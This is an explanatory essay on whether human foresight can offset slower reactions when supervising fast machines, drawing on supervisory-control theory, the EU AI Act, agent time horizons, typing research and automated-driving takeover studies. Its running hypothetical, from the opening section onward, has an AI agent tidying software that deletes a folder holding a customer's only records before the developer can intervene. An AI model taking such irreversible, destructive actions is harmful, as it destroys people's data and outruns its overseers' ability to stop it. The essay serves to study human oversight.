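# Can human anticipation make up for machine speed in supervising AI?

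## What supervising a faster machine involves

In supervisory control, a computer runs a process from moment to moment while a person, called the supervisor or overseer, sets its task, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers developed the idea for power stations, aircraft and undersea robots. It now also applies to cars that steer themselves and to AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of their own actions, such as running commands or sending messages. In most of these settings, the machine acts faster than the supervisor can respond.

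How much a supervisor's slow reactions matter depends on the case. Suppose a driver is on a motorway in a car that steers itself and holds its own speed, and a car in the next lane is closing on a slow truck. The driver guesses that the other car will pull out and moves a foot to the brake before it signals. When it does pull out, the driver's slow reflexes hardly matter. Now suppose a developer has asked an AI agent to tidy up a company's software. The agent lists files, edits them, runs tests and deletes what looks unused, and its commands scroll by faster than anyone can read them. The developer knows that one abandoned-looking folder holds the only copy of a customer's records, but the agent deletes it before the developer reaches that command.

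People who think foresight and knowledge of the situation can make up for a slow response tend to conflate three claims. The first is that people anticipate some events earlier than machines do, where anticipation means recognising from early signs what is likely to happen and acting or preparing before it does. The second, about contextual judgement, is that people know facts or aims that the machine lacks or does not weigh properly. The third is that people can act on their foresight or knowledge before the harm is done. Any of these can be true while the others are false. The developer was right about the folder but acted too late. A driver can have both hands on the wheel and plenty of time, yet foresee nothing that the car's sensors have not already picked up. An experiment in which drivers predict lane changes from video clips would measure anticipation, but not whether the same drivers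 would brake in time.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It defines human oversight as monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary to reduce risk. Intervention depends on the understanding to recognise that something needs doing and the control to do it. Anticipation and contextual judgement are part of understanding, while acting in time is part of control. The paper also distinguishes more and less demanding forms of oversight. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person notices bad behaviour and decides whether to replace the machine's decision with a human one. The most demanding form is synergy, where person and machine together do better than either alone. A driver who takes the wheel only when the car signals is performing a handover and needs no special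 foresight, but noticing trouble that the car has missed requires more of the driver.

### The five functions of a supervisor

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, divided the supervisor's work into five functions. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) sets them out as a cycle, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies that cycle to AI agents.

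| Function | What the supervisor does | The developer's version | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decides what the machine should do and when it should stop | Decides what to tidy and what is off limits | Before the machine acts |
| Teach | Instructs or programs the machine | Writes the prompt, sets the permissions | Before the machine acts |
| Monitor | Watches normal operation and makes small adjustments | Follows the commands as they run | While the machine acts |
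| Intervene | Breaks into the automatic control to stop a task, start another or handle an emergency | Halts the agent | While the machine acts |
| Learn | Draws lessons for the next plan | Reads the log, rewrites the instructions | Afterwards |

Only monitoring and intervening have to keep pace with the machine. A developer can spend a week on the plan or the log, however fast the agent runs. Sheridan and Hennessy drew the cycle as nested loops, with feedback at very short intervals within monitoring, at intermediate intervals between intervening and instructing, and at long intervals between learning and planning.

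A person can supervise a faster machine without matching it step for step. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy describe, designers had electronics trigger the most urgent responses to extreme faults, such as inserting boron rods or injecting coolant at high pressure. Operators handle the follow-up actions and milder failures, where they have some time to act. The simplest case in the same work is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button, which reverses the automatic closing. The operator can anticipate the problem in time because lift doors are slow.

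In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that once a machine runs an industrial process, the operator is left to check that it is working correctly and, if it is not, to call someone more experienced or take over. So automation leaves people with the functions in which the machine's speed puts them at a disadvantage. Baum and colleagues conclude that supervision has to shift toward the other three functions. In what they call anticipatory oversight, people set goals, limits and stopping conditions before an agent acts, and revise them after inspecting what it did. The driver uses foresight differently, to anticipate one particular event while the machine is already running.

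### Approval, monitoring and the levels of driving automation

A supervisor can control a running machine in two ways. Under approval, often called "human in the loop", each action waits until a person agrees to it. Under monitoring, or "human on the loop", the machine goes ahead and the person can stop it. If the supervisor responds slowly, a machine that needs approval loses time, while one that is only monitored may do damage before the supervisor reacts.

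Software can usually wait for a person's approval, since an agent does no harm by pausing before it deletes a folder. This gives a developer an advantage over a driver, whose car cannot wait at motorway speed. But approving every action becomes impractical when there are many of them. Baum and colleagues use the example of a research-group leader whose agent sorts her messages, drafts replies and schedules meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. At forty an hour she would face a decision every ninety seconds, and might as well answer the routine messages herself. Genuine review of each action, they argue, leaves the agent making only individually approved decisions, which defeats the reason for delegating. Checking only overall patterns from time to time preserves the agent's independence, but it is too coarse to prevent harms that become visible only once they have added up.

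This is a good argument against requiring approval for every action, but a much weaker one against requiring it for a few. A developer can let the agent edit and test freely but require it to ask before it deletes anything. Baum and colleagues themselves provide for such escalation conditions, which are rules set in advance that determine when an agent must stop and ask a person. The difficulty is then knowing beforehand which actions should require approval.

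For cars, approval of each action is out of the question, and the issue is how much monitoring the driver still has to do. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. Three of its levels matter here:

- At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and correct the car without waiting for a warning.
- At Level 3 the car does the watching under set conditions, such as motorway traffic. The driver may look away, but must take over when the car requests it.
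- At Level 4 the car needs nobody to take over within the area and conditions for which its makers designed it. If it gets into difficulty there, it brings itself to a safe stop.

In Sheridan's terms, a Level 2 driver both monitors and intervenes, a Level 3 driver only intervenes, and a Level 4 car needs neither from its passengers. The levels describe who does what, not how well the cars drive. They affect anticipation because a Level 2 driver is supposed to be watching the road and may see trouble coming, while a Level 3 driver who is reading email has no chance to see it until the request to take over arrives.

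### Situation awareness

The driver with the email has lost situation awareness. In the standard account, published in 1995, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant things in one's surroundings, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what they will do next. The motorway driver perceives a car and a truck, understands that the gap between them is shrinking, and projects that the car will change lane. Projection is the relevant level here because a supervisor can start a correction early only if they know early that it will be needed.

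But projection depends on the levels beneath it, and for the developer those fail first. When commands pass faster than anyone can read them, the developer can understand little of what is happening and has even less basis for projecting what comes next. Sheridan and Hennessy gave a general warning that the supervisor of a complex, semi-autonomous system cannot be aware of everything happening in it at once, and may be unable to take in every relevant factor even with full access to the information.

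They also regarded predicting the consequences of an action as fundamental to control, and said that both the operator's mental model and the computer's model of the process provide this ability. Since the machine predicts too, a supervisor's foresight helps only if it extends further ahead than the machine's or covers events the machine misses, and only if it leaves time to respond. In 1984, Sheridan and Hennessy reported a common belief that, in most complex processes, human supervisors were far better than any computer control system at handling nonroutine circumstances, partly because engineers could not express the goals or the system's behaviour in numbers. That reason is weaker for AI agents that take their goals in ordinary language.

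### What the law requires and what agents now do

The question has a legal side. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act obliges the providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as consolidated to 27 July 2026, lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

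- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Most of this describes monitoring a system with the power to stop it. The article requires a strict form of approval only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article does not specify how quickly a person must be able to respond.

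These duties do not apply yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and late national enforcement arrangements as reasons for the delay, since these had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected.

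Many agents may fall outside Article 14 even then. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The high-risk class covers certain regulated products and their safety components, plus eight listed areas of use, such as education and justice. An agent that tidies a company's files doesn't obviously fit any of these categories. For agents that do qualify, Gardhouse and colleagues think the article assumes too much about people's ability to follow the system's behaviour in real time and to halt or reverse what it does. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, and some actions cannot be undone. They add that a kill switch works only if somebody has specified in advance which events trigger it. That is true of automatic switches, but a person with a stop button needs only to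 recognise trouble quickly enough to stop it.

The tasks that agents can complete have grown longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on software tasks, compared with about five for the version released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. By November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a press report on METR's latest update. Faisal also reports that the models still fall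 short of people where the work calls for judgement. The full title of the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

Figures from real workplaces are much lower. The commentator Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The tasks probably explain part of the difference. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria a computer can check, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge.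 An agent that can do a day's work on a well-specified software task may therefore manage far less on a messy one, where a supervisor is also more likely to know something the agent does not.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, partly because they take fewer steps and partly because they write code more quickly. An agent can therefore do a day's worth of a skilled programmer's work in a few hours, and a developer who wants to follow all of it as it happens has to read at several times the pace of a human colleague's work.

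## How foresight can make up for a slow response

In 1984 the psychologist Timothy Salthouse published experiments on typists aged 19 to 72. The older typists typed just as fast as the younger ones, even though they tapped more slowly and reacted more slowly when they had to choose between responses. Hambrick (1998), in a summary of the work, writes that one might naively expect someone whose reactions are about 100 milliseconds slower to type about 20 fewer words a minute.

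Older typists probably made up for slower reactions by preparing for letters further ahead. Salthouse tested this by having people copy text from a display that showed only 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 or 19 of the coming letters. A typist who normally works from the next three letters types at full speed when the display shows five, but slows down when it shows one. Psychologists call the smallest preview that still allows normal speed the eye-hand span. Older typists had longer spans, and Hambrick estimates that this gave them 254 to 360 milliseconds of extra preparation time. That is more than enough to offset a reaction that is 100 milliseconds slower.

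A second experiment, by Salthouse (1985), used 29 typists aged 18 to 43. Each keystroke moved the text one place to the left. The typists began with 11 characters in view and lost two after every 50 keystrokes until only one remained, and then the window widened again. They kept close to their normal speed until they could see fewer than four or five characters. In another test the text vanished without warning, and they kept typing correctly for about 13 characters. They had read two or three words ahead, but needed to see only about one word ahead to keep up their speed.

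Faster typists had longer spans. Those above 80 words a minute needed to see 5.5 characters ahead on average, against 2.7 for those between 40 and 60. Both spans amount to roughly 0.7 seconds of typing. The faster typist has to see twice as many letters ahead to get the same amount of time, and anyone supervising a faster machine likewise has to see more of its actions ahead.

Reading ahead helps typists because their work on successive letters overlaps. In Salthouse's model, a typist reads a chunk of text, breaks it into letters, converts each letter into a movement and then makes the movement. A typist who takes longer over each letter can therefore type at the same rate by starting each one sooner.

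The result calls for caution because Salthouse's method requires a sample in which older and younger people perform equally well overall. The typists' equal speed therefore partly reflects who took part, and the finding is about how equally good typists of different ages reach that speed. Salthouse also conceded that the older typists might have been much faster when they were young. He thought fast typists had long spans because typing faster requires having more letters ready. That explanation fits the age difference less well, because the older typists had longer spans without typing any faster. In Georgia Tech's *Processing Rate and Adult Age Differences in Cognition*, the final report on his research grant, Salthouse concluded that slowing with age may matter very little to people who are very experienced in the activity.

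Typing is an easy case for foresight, though, because the page shows what is coming. A driver or a developer has to infer it.

### When a slower person acts first

Two quantities determine whether foresight makes up for a slow response. The lead, A, is how long before a hazard becomes unmistakable a person or machine recognises it. The response time, R, is the time from recognising the hazard to starting a correction. Someone with a lead of three seconds and a response time of one second starts the correction two seconds before the hazard becomes unmistakable. In general the correction starts A − R before that moment, so a person acts no later than a machine when

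A(human) − R(human) ≥ A(machine) − R(machine)

or, rearranged,

A(human) − A(machine) ≥ R(human) − R(machine).

Human foresight can make up for a slower response only if the person anticipates a problem earlier than the machine does, by at least the difference in their response times. A driver who sees trouble two seconds ahead has no advantage over a car that detects it just as early and responds faster.

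*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) sets out response times for automated cars and human drivers from UN Regulation 157, which governs the approval of cars that drive themselves on motorways. One formula in the regulation allows an automated car 0.35 seconds to perceive a danger and brake firmly. In the regulation's model, a competent and careful human driver takes 0.75 seconds to react and another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking. To brake fully as early as the machine, this driver has to recognise the danger one second sooner, and at 130 km/h the car covers 36 metres in that time. These figures are for a driver who is already in control. A driver who has to take over from the automation usually needs longer.

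Preparation can shorten the response itself. The model driver uses part of the 0.75 seconds to move a foot off the accelerator. The motorway driver who suspects that a car will pull out can do this in advance by holding a foot over the brake, and loses almost nothing if the suspicion is wrong.

A supervisor who acts before the machine may still be too late, because a correction takes time to work. For example, a car closing on another at 50 km/h needs more than two seconds to lose that speed at the regulation's firm braking rate. Sometimes the machine's speed doesn't matter. The agent that deletes the customer's records never detects the hazard, so the developer only has to act before the deletion. Knowing about the folder is then useful even if it gives the developer only a few seconds' lead.

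### Acting before one is sure

A longer lead has a price, because early signs are less reliable than late ones. Many cars close on a slow truck and then brake behind it. A driver who slows for every one of them will often slow for nothing. If the intervention is certain to work, it is worth making when

probability of harm × size of harm > cost of intervening.

Suppose a crash counts as 1,000 units of harm, braking hard as 50 because it risks a rear-end collision, and easing off the accelerator as 1. Easing off is then worthwhile once the chance of a crash exceeds one in 1,000, but hard braking is worthwhile only once it exceeds one in 20. As a danger develops, easing off can therefore be worthwhile well before hard braking is.

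A driver who follows this rule perfectly will look overcautious. When the chance of a crash is just above one in 1,000, easing off is the right decision, even though it nearly always turns out to have been unnecessary. A high rate of false alarms is therefore not enough to show that someone has poor judgement, because that also depends on how much is lost with each false alarm.

If the intervention may fail, its benefit shrinks in proportion. If easing off prevents only half of the crashes, for example, a crash must be twice as likely for easing off to be worthwhile. The rule also compares acting now with never acting, whereas a supervisor can often wait for a clearer sign. Waiting is sensible as long as it leaves enough time for the correction to work. Someone who responds slowly has to stop waiting sooner than a fast machine does, and so has to decide on weaker evidence. To be as safe as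 the machine, the person has to accept more false alarms or be better at reading early signs.

### Predicting steps and predicting plans

The developer has to predict what the agent will do from its instructions and its actions so far. Suppose the agent takes an action every 2 seconds and the developer needs 30 seconds to judge whether an action is acceptable. To have a verdict ready when the action comes, the developer must foresee it 15 steps ahead. If the forecast of each step is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 15 are right is 0.98^15, or about 74%.

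If the agent runs ten times faster, it takes 150 steps in the 30 seconds the developer still needs to respond, and the chance of foreseeing all of them falls to about 5%. To get back to 74%, the developer would have to predict each step correctly 99.8% of the time, making a tenth as many mistakes. These numbers are only an illustration, but with any fixed rate of independent errors, a person whose response time stays the same becomes less likely to foresee every step as the machine speeds up.

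Predicting where the steps lead doesn't require predicting each step. A taxi passenger can be confident of reaching the airport without knowing which turns the driver will take, since many routes go there. Similarly, the developer doesn't need to know the order in which the agent will open files to predict that, if told to remove whatever looks unused, it will probably delete a folder that nobody has opened for a year. That is one prediction about the task, whereas the earlier example needed 150 predictions about steps. If the agent ran ten times faster, the deletion would happen sooner but would be no less likely.

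The calculation also assumed that errors are independent, but errors about a plan tend to occur together. A developer who has understood the plan will foresee most of the steps, while one who has misunderstood it will get many of them wrong. In the extreme case, where the only source of error is a 2% chance of misreading the plan, the developer foresees what matters 98% of the time, whether the task takes 15 steps or 150.

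Such forecasts can still fail, because an agent may change its plan when a test breaks or it finds something unexpected, and a longer task gives it more occasions to do so. A forecast about the plan is also vague about timing. It gives the developer good reason to protect the folder before starting the agent, but little help in spotting the command that deletes the folder as the log scrolls past.

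### A test on motorway traffic

The condition can be checked against recorded behaviour in road traffic. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, was the first global regulation for approving automated driving systems. It covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway, at first only up to 60 km/h. Such a car is meant to avoid any crash that a competent and careful human driver could avoid. To decide which crashes those are, testers put a simulated driver into the situation. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, it counts as preventable and the automated car must avoid it too. Waymo, the robotaxi company, also uses simulated reference drivers to judge its cars.

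Mattas and colleagues compared four such models, mainly on cut-ins, in which a car from the next lane moves in ahead. Two of them react only once the danger is close. One comes from a formula in the regulation. When the other car crosses the line, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is greater than

closing speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds.

The fraction allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allows for perceiving the danger and activating the brakes. At a closing speed of 50 km/h the total is about 1.5 seconds, and the regulation does not require the car to avoid a collision that is less than that time away. The other reactive model, the competent and careful driver, simulates a driver who notices when another car has moved a set distance from the middle of its lane and brakes hard after a reaction time, but only if a collision is less than two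 seconds away.

The other two models anticipate. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a framework from Intel and its driving-technology company Mobileye, calculates how much room the car needs ahead and to the side, and brakes hard when it has too little of both. Mattas and colleagues' own fuzzy safety model projects the paths of both cars. If the paths are likely to meet, it brakes in proportion to the danger, gently at first. It is called "fuzzy" because it uses a kind of logic in which a situation can be partly safe.

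Mattas and colleagues picked out the 99 most severe cut-ins from drone recordings of traffic at six places on motorways near Cologne. In each, a collision had at some point been five seconds away or less. No recording contained a crash, so the human drivers had coped with all 99 cut-ins and the right answer in every case was "preventable". To check for overreaction, they also ran the models on 243,897 pairs of cars that stayed in neighbouring lanes.

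| Model | Type | Assumed response time | Cut-ins wrongly classed as unpreventable (of 99) | Braked for a car that stayed in its lane (of 243,897) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation formula | Reactive | 0.35 s | 14 | 0 |
| Competent and careful driver | Reactive | 0.75 s | 9 | 3 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Anticipating | 0.75 s | 0 | 786 |
| Fuzzy safety model | Anticipating | 0.75 s | 0 | 15,782 |

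The model with the fastest response did worst on the cut-ins. Both anticipating models took more than twice as long to respond, at 0.75 seconds, but avoided every crash. The fuzzy model succeeded because it started braking sooner, not because it could brake harder. Its limit was 6 m/s², the same as the formula's and below the competent and careful driver's 7.6 m/s². The real drivers also started sooner. In the cases classed as unpreventable under the reactive models, they never braked harder than 3 m/s², about half the limit used in the formula. In three of the recordings that Mattas and colleagues show in detail, the driver had begun to slow down a few seconds before the other car reached the line.

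The 99 cut-ins are a one-sided test, since a model that braked whenever it saw a car would have scored perfectly. The last column of the table corrects for this, and the fuzzy model did worst on it. The fuzzy model's designers also ran the comparison, but regardless of who ran it, the two reactive models failed on recorded traffic that ordinary drivers handled without trouble.

Anticipation made no difference in another scenario, the cut-out, in which the car in front changes lane and reveals a stationary obstacle. There was nothing to anticipate until that car began to move aside. None of the models that Mattas and colleagues tried hit the obstacle at speeds up to 60 km/h, and each crashed in a few cases at higher speeds. The lead is the same for all of them, so the outcome depends on response time and brakes, which gives a machine the advantage.

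### Near-crashes

Most of the Cologne drivers had time to spare. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) looked at more dangerous cut-ins in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*. By then the regulation included both the competent and careful driver and the fuzzy safety model as reference drivers, and the researchers tested both models on 38 near-crashes from the United States. The near-crashes came from a project that had fitted cameras and radar to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. In each, a slower car had cut in abruptly and the volunteer had braked suddenly to avoid it.

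The researchers reconstructed each event, removed the driver's braking and kept the car at a constant speed until the model decided to brake. When neither the driver nor the model braked, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

The competent and careful driver model braked later than the real driver in most cases, by a median of 0.5 seconds, and crashed three times. The comparison covers 34 events and excludes four others because the model never braked in them and no crash followed. The fuzzy model braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the real drivers and never crashed.

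The difference seems to come from how the drivers and the model respond to the other car's sideways movement. Of the real drivers, 63% began to brake while the other car was still entirely in its own lane. The competent and careful model did so in only 35% of the events in which it braked. It brakes a fixed time after the other car has moved a fixed distance, however fast that car is moving sideways. In all three of its crashes, the other car was crossing quickly. People seem to have responded to how fast the other car moved as well as how far, though Olleja and colleagues infer this partly from studies of rear-end crashes, where drivers react sooner when the situation is more urgent.

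None of the human drivers crashed, because the researchers studied only near-crashes. This makes people look somewhat better than they are, but probably not by much, since the 685 events from which the sample came included only three crashes. The researchers also excluded drivers whose distraction had contributed to the event, which is a bigger problem when applying the result to supervisors, whose attention may well wander. Other choices made the human drivers look worse. The project mostly identified events by harsh braking or swerving, so it would often have missed drivers who saw a cut-in coming and eased off early. Two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, an age group with less experience of spotting hazards. Olleja and colleagues think the sample represents average drivers or slightly worse, and conclude that a truly competent and careful driver would have braked earlier than these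 drivers did.

The reactive models in both studies are poor stand-ins for human drivers. They do not represent automated cars, so their failures do not show that people drive better than such cars. The fuzzy model is a set of equations that a car's computer could run. Using only the positions and speeds of the two cars, it braked before the human driver in 28 of the 38 near-crashes. Anticipation helped more than a fast response in these tests, but a machine can anticipate too, and Mattas and colleagues note that an automated car could respond in less than the 0.75 seconds they gave the model. To act sooner than such a car, people would have to notice something that positions and speeds do not reveal, such as the slow truck that gives the other driver a reason to change lane.

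### What early action depends on

A person can act early only if there is a visible cue. In the simulated cut-ins, the anticipating models gained most over the reactive ones when the other car started well ahead and drifted across slowly, which left time to detect the cut-in. A sudden swerve leaves much less time. When there is no cue, a driver can still leave a margin. Mattas and colleagues also simulated a car in front that brakes sharply, and the competent and careful driver never hit it, having kept a two-second gap from the start. But a permanent margin has disadvantages all the time, while those of responding to a cue arise only when one appears.

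The person also needs a sound model of how the process behaves. When Salthouse replaced the typists' text with random letters, older typists no longer had longer spans than younger ones, even though the letters were as visible as before. This suggests that their extra preparation relied on knowing the patterns of ordinary text. A poor model can cause harm. In some simulated cut-ins, the neighbouring car drifted over so slowly, and the other car was going so much faster, that the faster car would have passed safely at a steady speed. The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model braked as a precaution and caused a collision that no other model had. It correctly detected that the cars were close, but its rule did not account for which car would reach the point of conflict first.

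The remaining condition is that acting early must have little downside. The fuzzy model braked for about 6% of the cars that stayed in their own lanes, and Olleja and colleagues regard it as oversensitive. In five near-crashes it braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. They argue that no competent driver reacts to every small sideways movement, and that a regulation based on such a model might require automated cars to avoid crashes that no human could. The model does seem to brake too readily to describe how people drive.

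Whether the fuzzy model brakes too often to be a good way of avoiding crashes depends on how much harm unnecessary braking does. Most of its unnecessary braking was mild, and it braked hard less often than the real drivers in the same recordings. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety braked unnecessarily in a twentieth as many cases, but always hard, which is more likely to surprise the driver behind. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) have since run cut-in tests in which the fuzzy model sorted preventable cases by difficulty. This supports its grading of danger but doesn't show how often a car should brake for movements that turn out to be harmless.

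An AI agent can usually wait, so the developer often loses little by acting early. Even a faint suspicion that a folder holds a customer's only records is enough reason to spend a minute checking it. The developer still needs a cue, such as a list of the folders the agent plans to delete, before the agent starts deleting them.

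## How long people take to regain control of an automated car

The drivers in the cut-in recordings were already steering and braking, but someone whose car has been driving itself must first take back control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) brings together experiments in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to do this, and some took much longer.

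### From the alarm to the first deliberate input

Suppose the driver of a Level 3 car is reading email on a tablet when the car detects a broken-down van in its lane and sounds an alarm. The driver hears it, looks up, puts the tablet down and moves their hands to the wheel and feet to the pedals. They also have to understand what is wrong and what the surrounding traffic is doing, decide whether to brake or change lane, and start doing so. These stages overlap, since the driver can reach for the wheel while still scanning the road.

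Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, group the steps of a takeover into three stages. In orientation, the driver notices the alarm and turns from any other task to the road, but does not yet grasp the situation. In initialisation, the driver takes in more information, perhaps by glancing at the side mirror, and starts a chosen manoeuvre. In execution, the driver completes the manoeuvre. Takeover time runs from the alarm, or from the critical event if there is no alarm, to the first deliberate braking or steering. It excludes execution, so a driver with a short takeover time may still crash.

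Researchers need a threshold for counting a driver's action as deliberate. Most often they use a 2-degree turn of the steering wheel or a press of the brake pedal by a tenth of its travel. But Cao and colleagues found steering thresholds from 0.25 to 10 degrees, so two experiments can report different times for the same behaviour. Many experiments timed something other than a deliberate manoeuvre. Of the 71 papers in the review, 30 timed how long drivers took to switch the automation off, which may require only pressing a button, and 14 timed how long they took to get a hand to the wheel or a foot to the pedal.

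A driver with hands on the wheel is physically ready to take over but may not yet understand the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites two experiments in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed from one takeover situation to another. Drivers seem to reach for the wheel by reflex, since they would take longer in complicated situations if they first worked out what was happening.

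The first deliberate input is better evidence that a driver understands the situation, but it isn't proof, because a driver can brake hard just because an alarm sounded. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given seven seconds to take over acted after 2.89 seconds on average, but Liang and colleagues report that these drivers had low situation awareness.

### What makes a takeover faster or slower

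Zhang and colleagues collected 129 studies with 4,556 participants. From these they took 520 mean or median takeover times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. Nearly all the studies used driving simulators, and only five used a real car.

The 520 times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which drivers saw a 60-second countdown and were in no hurry. In another experiment, drivers took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but the tasks differed so much that this figure does not describe any particular takeover.

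Comparisons within a single study are more informative, because the researchers changed one condition and kept the others the same. The table gives the average differences that Zhang and colleagues found. An asterisk marks comparisons based on five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Compared with | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Long time budget | Short time budget | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device | No handheld device | +1.33 s |
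| Eyes closed* | Alert, with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic* | No traffic | +0.49 s |
| Visual task, hands free | No other task | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate* | Request that came as a surprise | −0.54 s |
| Any takeover request | No request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover | First takeover | −1.00 s |
| Warning by sound* | Visual warning only | −1.41 s |
| Warning by vibration* | Visual warning only | −1.41 s |

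Holding something slows a driver's takeover more than looking at something does. Reading from a mounted screen adds about 0.3 seconds, while using a handheld device adds more than a second. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the driving position than to perceive the alarm and work out what it meant. A dashboard holder might save the driver with the tablet more time than a better alarm would.

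The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the moment the automation reaches its limit. Drivers with more time take longer to take over, because people who have ten seconds have no reason to act in two. They check the mirrors and adjust their seat first. Zhang and colleagues distinguish how fast drivers can act from how fast they feel they need to, and takeover times reflect both. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all 520 takeover times and estimated the average for a common experimental set-up, with a Level 3 car, an audible alarm and a visual task that leaves the hands free. The estimated average was 2.15 seconds for urgent situations, which mostly means eight seconds or less to a collision, 2.75 seconds for moderately urgent ones and 3.43 seconds when there was little urgency.

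The same distinction may explain why age made no consistent difference, even in studies comparing people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older drivers react more slowly, but they may also be more cautious and take over promptly when younger drivers would wait. If so, they make up for slower reactions through caution, not by looking further ahead as Salthouse's typists did.

Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, and in 92 of the 129 studies the same people went through several conditions, so they had practice. An owner who has to take over for the first time in months is probably slower than these averages suggest. The averages also leave out drivers who never touched the controls, because they have no takeover time.

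Drivers took over faster in real test vehicles than in simulators. Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles, cite an analysis by Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the simulator figure. But manufacturers usually employ trained drivers to watch the road in their test vehicles. Their times suggest how quickly an attentive professional can take over, but are a poor guide to how quickly someone reading email would.

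### The slowest drivers

Safety depends more on the slow drivers than on the average one. Takeover times are skewed to the right, meaning that most are fairly close together and a few are much longer. Researchers often describe such times with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve.

Suppose takeover times are lognormal with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds. The mean is from Zhang and colleagues, and the standard deviation is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 1.45 seconds describes variation between group averages, not between individual drivers. Liang and colleagues list 28 groups of drivers in which the standard deviation of individual times ranged from 0.80 to 1.84 seconds, so 1.3 is plausible.

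| Driver | Takeover time | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.5 s | 89 m |
| Mean | 2.7 s | 98 m |
| Slowest 1% | more than 7.0 s | more than 250 m |
| Slowest 0.1% | more than 10.0 s | more than 360 m |

So one driver in a hundred would travel a quarter of a kilometre before starting to brake or steer, and would then need more room to slow down. This result is sensitive to the assumed standard deviation. If it were 0.9 seconds, the slowest 1% would take more than about 5.5 seconds.

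Conditions that raise the average takeover time also tend to widen the spread. The correlation between the mean and the standard deviation was 0.82 across the groups for which Zhang and colleagues had both figures. A handheld device therefore probably delays the slowest drivers by more than the 1.33 seconds it adds on average. A smooth curve also doesn't account for drivers who have fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn that such extreme cases may be the ones that cause accidents, and that nobody should use their averages to work out how much time is safe.

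### How much time to give the driver

Because a correction takes time to work, Liang and colleagues treat the time budget as the sum of two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

They looked at experiments from which researchers had recommended a time budget, and subtracted the takeover time from each recommendation to get the buffer. On average, the takeover took 2.65 seconds and the buffer was 6.00 seconds, so drivers make their first deliberate input less than a third of the way through the time that researchers think they should have. The recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the experiments used different speeds and hazards and the researchers judged success differently.

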